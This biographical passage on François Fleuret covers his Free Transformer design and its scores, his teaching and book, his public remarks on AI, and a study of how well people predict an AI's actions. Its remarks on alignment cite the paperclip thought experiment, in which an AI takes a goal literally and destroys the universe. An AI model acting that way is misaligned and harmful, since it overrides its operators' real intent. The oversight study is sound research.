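Training is the difficult part, because a random Z has no connection with the text the model is supposed to reproduce. If the text is a negative review, the model needs a Z that stands for "negative". Fleuret solved this with a variational autoencoder, a method that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published in 2013. A second network, the encoder, reads the whole training text, including the words still to come, and selects values of Z that suit it. The model then learns to predict the text given those values. After training, the model writes new text using random values of Z.

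The encoder could defeat the purpose by packing the text itself into Z. The model would then predict perfectly in training and be useless afterwards, when there is no text to pack. Fleuret limited this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\Bigl(0,\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(Q(Z_t\mid S)\,\big\|\,P(Z_t)\bigr)-\kappa\Bigr)$$

Here S is the text, T is its length in tokens, P is the uniform random choice and Q is the encoder's choice. D_KL measures how much information about the text each Z carries; he labels it "how much we cheat" in his slides. Only information beyond an allowance of κ per token adds to the penalty.

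He tested this on strings of 64 characters, each containing a block of eight identical letters at a random position and some scattered exclamation marks. With κ at 1/64 of a bit, the model made no visible use of Z. At 1/8 of a bit, Z determined where the block went. This is about what one would expect, since specifying one of the block's 57 possible positions takes about six bits and the allowance for the whole string is eight. At one bit, Z also determined the exclamation marks. At eight bits, Z contained the entire string, and the model produced garbled text when Z was random.

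The encoder adds little computation and memory because it shares the first half of the main model's layers and needs only one full layer of its own. The increase is 3.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3.1% for one with 8 billion. The encoder runs during training and when the model reads a prompt, but not when the model generates text.

Fleuret compared the new design with ordinary transformers of both sizes. The smaller models trained on 47 billion tokens and the larger ones on up to a trillion. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with an allowance of half a bit per token:

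| Test | 1.5B, standard | 1.5B, Free | 8B, standard | 8B, Free |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 29.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 11.2 | 14.8 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25.2 | 26.1 | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19.9 | 19.9 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 59.3 | 59.4 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
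| ARC Challenge (school science) | 40.0 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| RACE (reading, harder part) | 39.0 | 39.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 8.1 | 7.3 | 24.8 | 24.7 |

At 8 billion parameters, the Free Transformer did better on eight of the 16 tests. On the other eight, its scores stayed the same or fell by up to about one point. Fleuret emphasised the gains in programming and mathematics, which require some reasoning, but several of these gains are based on very few questions. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and the small model's 44% improvement came from solving 13 of them instead of the standard model's nine. The gain on MMLU is more convincing because that test has about 14,000 questions. The small models were close to guessing on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so their scores there are not very informative.

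The results also fluctuated from one setting to another. In a shorter run at 8 billion parameters, the standard model scored 35.6% on CommonsenseQA. The Free Transformer scored 29.2% with an allowance of a quarter of a bit, 45.0% with half a bit and 34.6% with one bit. Fleuret chose half a bit for the longer run after seeing these scores. With four bits, the encoder passed the text through and performance collapsed. However, the new design may have been at a disadvantage, because he had kept training settings that Meta had tuned for the standard model.

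In the slides for a talk, also called *The Free Transformer*, he reported another long run, with one bit. It raised the mathematics score further, to 34.7%, but HumanEval+ fell to 26.2%, just below the standard model's score. His summary began "Seems to work" and listed performance at very large scale as an open question. The long runs were small by industry standards, since Meta had trained its own Llama 3 model of the same size on about 15 trillion tokens, 15 times as many.

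## Teaching, the Little Book of Deep Learning and public statements on AI

Fleuret began teaching in 1993, with a programming class at the Lycée Buffon in Paris. His early machine learning classes at EPFL were small, and one he taught with two colleagues in 2013 had 12 students. In 2018 he started a deep learning course, which more than 200 people took in its first year.

### The deep learning course

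Fleuret developed the course at Idiap and taught it at EPFL as EE-559. He lists more than 340 students for 2020 and more than 460 in both 2021 and 2022. The year the course began, he also taught a shorter introduction in Kigali, in a master's programme of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences.

From 2021 he also gave the full course at the University of Geneva, as 14x050, to more than 40 students a year. The University of Geneva's *Deep Learning 14X050* lists it as compulsory for the master's degree in computer science, with two hours each of lectures, exercises and practical work a week. He stopped teaching the EPFL version, EE-559, after 2022. Andrea Cavallaro now teaches it, and the syllabus in EPFL's *Deep learning* includes the ethics of collecting data.

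The lectures come in 13 parts. The first introduces tensors, the arrays of numbers in which a program stores images, text and its own parameters. Students work with them in PyTorch, a free library for neural networks from Meta's FAIR laboratory. The second part covers what can go wrong when a program learns from examples. A program with many parameters can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, so students learn to test it on data kept out of training.

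Fleuret then goes back to the perceptron, an artificial neuron from the 1950s, and builds up from it to networks of several layers. This part also explains gradient descent, the method behind nearly all training of neural networks. For a single parameter w, each step is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

where L is the program's error on the training examples and η sets the size of the step. Suppose that the error is (w − 3)², that w starts at 0 and that η is 0.1. The slope dL/dw is then −6, so w moves to 0.6 and the error falls from 9 to 5.76. A large network needs such a slope for each of its millions or billions of parameters. Backpropagation, the next topic, finds them all in one pass by working backwards from the last layer and reusing the results along the way.

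Parts four to six cover how to make networks deeper while keeping them trainable. Students then move on to the main applications and study networks that compress and restore images, networks for computer vision, and ways of looking inside a trained network to see what it responds to. The last four parts cover programs that generate images and sound, recurrent networks, and finally attention and the transformer.

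Fleuret has put almost all of this course material online for free. It includes 1,107 slides and more than 20 hours of recorded lectures, in 62 short pieces. He also offers printable handouts with notes, which he prepared with the help of Olivier Canévet, one of his former doctoral students. For the exercises, a helper program loads 1,000 images of handwritten digits instead of the full 60,000, so students can check their code quickly. Anyone may use the material for ordinary academic teaching, but Fleuret forbids commercial use, including on a "youtube loaded with ads".

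The public lectures are still useful for the fundamentals, which have changed little, but less so as a guide to current systems. None is devoted to diffusion models such as DIAMOND, or to turning a language model into an assistant. The University of Geneva's *Deep Learning / cours* (2025) has newer recordings, from autumn 2025, but only university members can watch them.

### The Little Book of Deep Learning

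Fleuret has kept *The Little Book of Deep Learning* more up to date than the public lectures. He released it in April 2023 as a free PDF with pages shaped like a phone screen. The paperback is also small, at 108 × 175 mm and 179 pages. The book is for readers with a background in science, engineering or mathematics.

In the foreword, Fleuret writes that most of deep learning is not hard to understand, but that it is complicated to learn because it draws on so many subjects, from linear algebra and probability to high-performance computing. He therefore limited the book to what a reader needs to understand a few important models. The first part covers learning from data, efficient computation and training. The second describes the components of a network and how they are combined, and the third describes applications such as recognising objects and generating text.

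This meant cutting a good deal. Recurrent networks take up a whole part of the course but get only a short note in the book, in a closing section called "The missing bits". In 2024 Fleuret added a point there about their speed. A standard recurrent network needs T steps in a row to read T tokens. Some newer versions can combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. For 1,024 tokens, this means about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

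He also updated the book as the field developed. In September 2023 he added an explanation of how developers train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He also corrected his description of the original transformer and a figure's energy label, which was too large by a factor of a thousand. The May 2024 edition has a new chapter on getting results with little computing power. Its methods include quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits, and training a small set of extra parameters while leaving a large model unchanged. Version 1.3, from 12 May 2026, has a new section on large-scale training.

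Fleuret counted more than 500,000 downloads of the book in the first year. *Biography*, on his website, gives more than 600,000 for July 2024, and by 2026 he reported more than a million. The number of readers is probably lower, since some people will have downloaded more than one version. Fleuret sells the paperback for $9, while someone else sells a copy on Amazon for $40 without his permission. He has written that he has better things to do with his time than pursue the lawsuit needed to stop this.

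### Public statements

Fleuret was explaining AI to general audiences well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He spoke to high school students and mathematics teachers, and in 2021 he took part in an introductory course for members of the Swiss parliament. Since that release, most of his statements to the press have been about language models.

On 11 January 2023 the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* published Fleuret's *Il faut qu’on parle de ChatGPT* ("We need to talk about ChatGPT"). He wrote that a language model merely adds one word after another, each fitting statistically with those before it, without a goal, a plan or hidden thoughts. In his view, what it wrote was often true only as a side effect of imitation. He still thought the technology was important. Predicting the next word well takes a lot of knowledge of history and physics as well as grammar, and he saw no sign that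 progress was slowing.

He expected that language models would, at a minimum, automate many white-collar jobs that had seemed safe, including editing, analysis, graphic design and psychological support. He was less sure about other effects, such as what purpose a long letter would serve if everyone had a secretary that could write it from a few points and another that could reduce it back to a few points. He ended by writing that it would be wise to prepare, but gave no timescale for the job losses and no advice on how to prepare.

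Six months later he withdrew the claim about planning. In *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* ("The robot worth a billion monkeys"), an interview in the July–August 2023 issue of the magazine Nota, he said that experiments he had since done showed that such a program anticipates later words while computing the next one. He did not describe the experiments, but the idea is plausible, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found stronger evidence when they examined a model's internal computations as it wrote rhyming verse. The model had often selected possible rhymes before it began the line.

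The monkeys in the title come from his explanation of why nobody fully understands these systems. In it, billions of monkeys type computer programs at random. Someone tests whether each program gives 3 for 9, 9 for 81 and 10 for 100, and keeps one that passes thousands of such tests. That person has a program for square roots and knows exactly where it came from, but has no idea how it works. The comparison illustrates this point well, though it makes training sound more wasteful than it is. As Fleuret also explained to Nota, gradient descent improves one program step by step rather than testing random programs until one works.

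He had also been testing whether ChatGPT could reason, using invented animals so that it could not have read the answer anywhere. He told it that bruixes hunt blozufs, and that flurbs are bigger than bruixes and could kill them if angry, but don't usually hunt them. He then asked why blozufs often stay near herds of flurbs. ChatGPT answered that the flurbs might protect them from the bruixes. Fleuret thought that examples like this made it hard to deny that the program had some ability to reason. However, it may still have relied on a familiar pattern from texts about real animals.

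In the same interview he said that ChatGPT might learn to search the web and cite what it found within about two years, a prediction that proved correct. He said this would surprise him far less than what ChatGPT could already do. He thought it would be harder for such a system to teach humanity something new.

*Nota* also asked him about the "existential threat" of AI and about alignment, which he explained as the question of whether the goal people give a program matches what they really want. His example was a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, in which people tell an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. A person would understand that the instruction has reasonable limits, but the AI might take it literally and destroy the universe to make paperclips. Fleuret presented this as a fear about programs that can act on their own, and mentioned Auto-GPT,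 a program from that spring that could give itself new instructions.

He added that people in the field did not really expect an AI to wake up one morning and decide to eliminate humanity. They were more worried that people would misuse these programs, especially to spread propaganda and drown out political opponents online. He was describing other people's worries and did not estimate how likely any of them was. His answer also moved away from the question, since propaganda does not by itself threaten human survival, whereas the AI in the paperclip story does so without anyone misusing it.

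*Intelligence artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux*, a set of slides by Fleuret for a general audience, gives a broader list of problems, including legal liability, declining trust in the media, the power of very large companies, and an arms race. It also shows how fragile image recognition can be. A network that had correctly recognised a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, labelled it a sundial after a carefully chosen change to the pixels. Fleuret lists safety and interpretability (the study of how a trained network arrives at its results) among the likely developments. He has worked on both, with 205,000 francs from the Hasler Foundation for 2022 to 2025.

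In the *Campus* interview with Monnet and Vos, published after he joined Meta, he was more careful about reasoning. He said the word is hard to define, but that ChatGPT does something he called "quasi-reasoning". For example, it can work out that a pizza that tastes of cardboard is bad without having tasted either. He warned that AI systems can still fail badly in situations unlike their training data, as a self-driving car might behind a lorry carrying traffic lights. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its training data. If one hospital receives all the serious covid cases, a program for reading chest X-rays may learn to recognise the hospital's name in the margin instead of the disease.

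His most definite prediction in that interview was about loneliness. He expected artificial friends to become very popular, because people who find company difficult could have friends who are funny, subtle and touching. A Formula 1 fan could have friends who know everything about the sport but hide some of it so as not to humiliate him. Fleuret thought some people would withdraw into this world. He guaranteed a social problem like that of the *hikikomori*, people in Japan who cut themselves off from society, sometimes for years, and was surprised that it got so little attention in public debate. He offered no evidence for how many people would be affected.

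Fleuret has also discussed AI on Swiss public radio and television. Avis d'expert‧e‧s, an archive of broadcasts with Swiss academics, includes one with him about the worldwide spread of AI and the issues it raises, from 11 February 2025, the second day of an international AI summit in Paris. It also lists two earlier broadcasts with him, from February and March 2023. On 7 June 2026, he contrasted transformers with recurrent networks in a social media post. His work on linear attention had brought these two designs together.

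### Predicting what an AI will do

People who supervise a trained network need at least some idea of when it will fail, even if nobody fully understands how it works. Fleuret worked on this problem in a project on human control of security systems. The project combined international humanitarian law with psychology. The Swiss National Science Foundation paid 591,000 francs for it from 2020 to 2024, and Fleuret managed 166,000 of that.

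*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli et al., 2023), which Fleuret wrote with six others, compared how well people predict an AI with how well they predict another person. The study used a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. In June 2022, 119 students in Zurich each played 30 rounds to get to know the game, and landed successfully only about one time in ten.

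The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a trained human player. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the flight, and the student had to guess whether the landing would succeed. Correct guesses could earn them money. Half the point of the design was in the choice of recordings, which gave the AI and the human the same success rate, so neither was easier to predict simply because it nearly always won. One group of students knew who was flying and the other did not. These are the percentages of correct guesses:

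| Recording | AI | Human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successful landing, student knew who was flying | 61.6 | 69.8 |
| Failed landing, student knew who was flying | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| Successful landing, student did not know | 58.6 | 65.6 |
| Failed landing, student did not know | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The students were worse at predicting the AI in every case. Knowing who was flying made no significant difference, so Kandul and colleagues attributed the gap to the way the AI flew. People usually steadied the ship above the middle and then came down. The AI tended to touch down outside the flags and slide along the ground until it was between them, a method it had found by trial and error.

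Six in ten of the recordings ended in success, so a student who guessed "success" every time would have been right 60% of the time. All the results were above the 50% expected from a coin toss, but for the AI, the students' overall rate was between 58 and 59%, slightly worse than guessing "success" every time.

They also failed to notice that the AI was harder to predict. When asked how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same number for the AI and the human. Students who landed more often in the game were no better at predicting, but they were more confident that they had predicted well. This could be a problem in a real control room, because an experienced operator might see no need for help.

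The experiment differs from a real control room, however. The students were beginners who could only guess, not intervene, and nobody told them after each landing whether they had been right. A supervisor who saw the outcomes might soon learn that sliding in from the side was normal for this AI. Missing a failure was also no worse for the students than missing a success, whereas in a security system it could be far worse. The result also does not mean that a person should replace the AI. Kandul and colleagues deliberately made the two equally successful, and pointed out that where an AI performs better, people have to weigh that advantage against the difficulty of predicting it.
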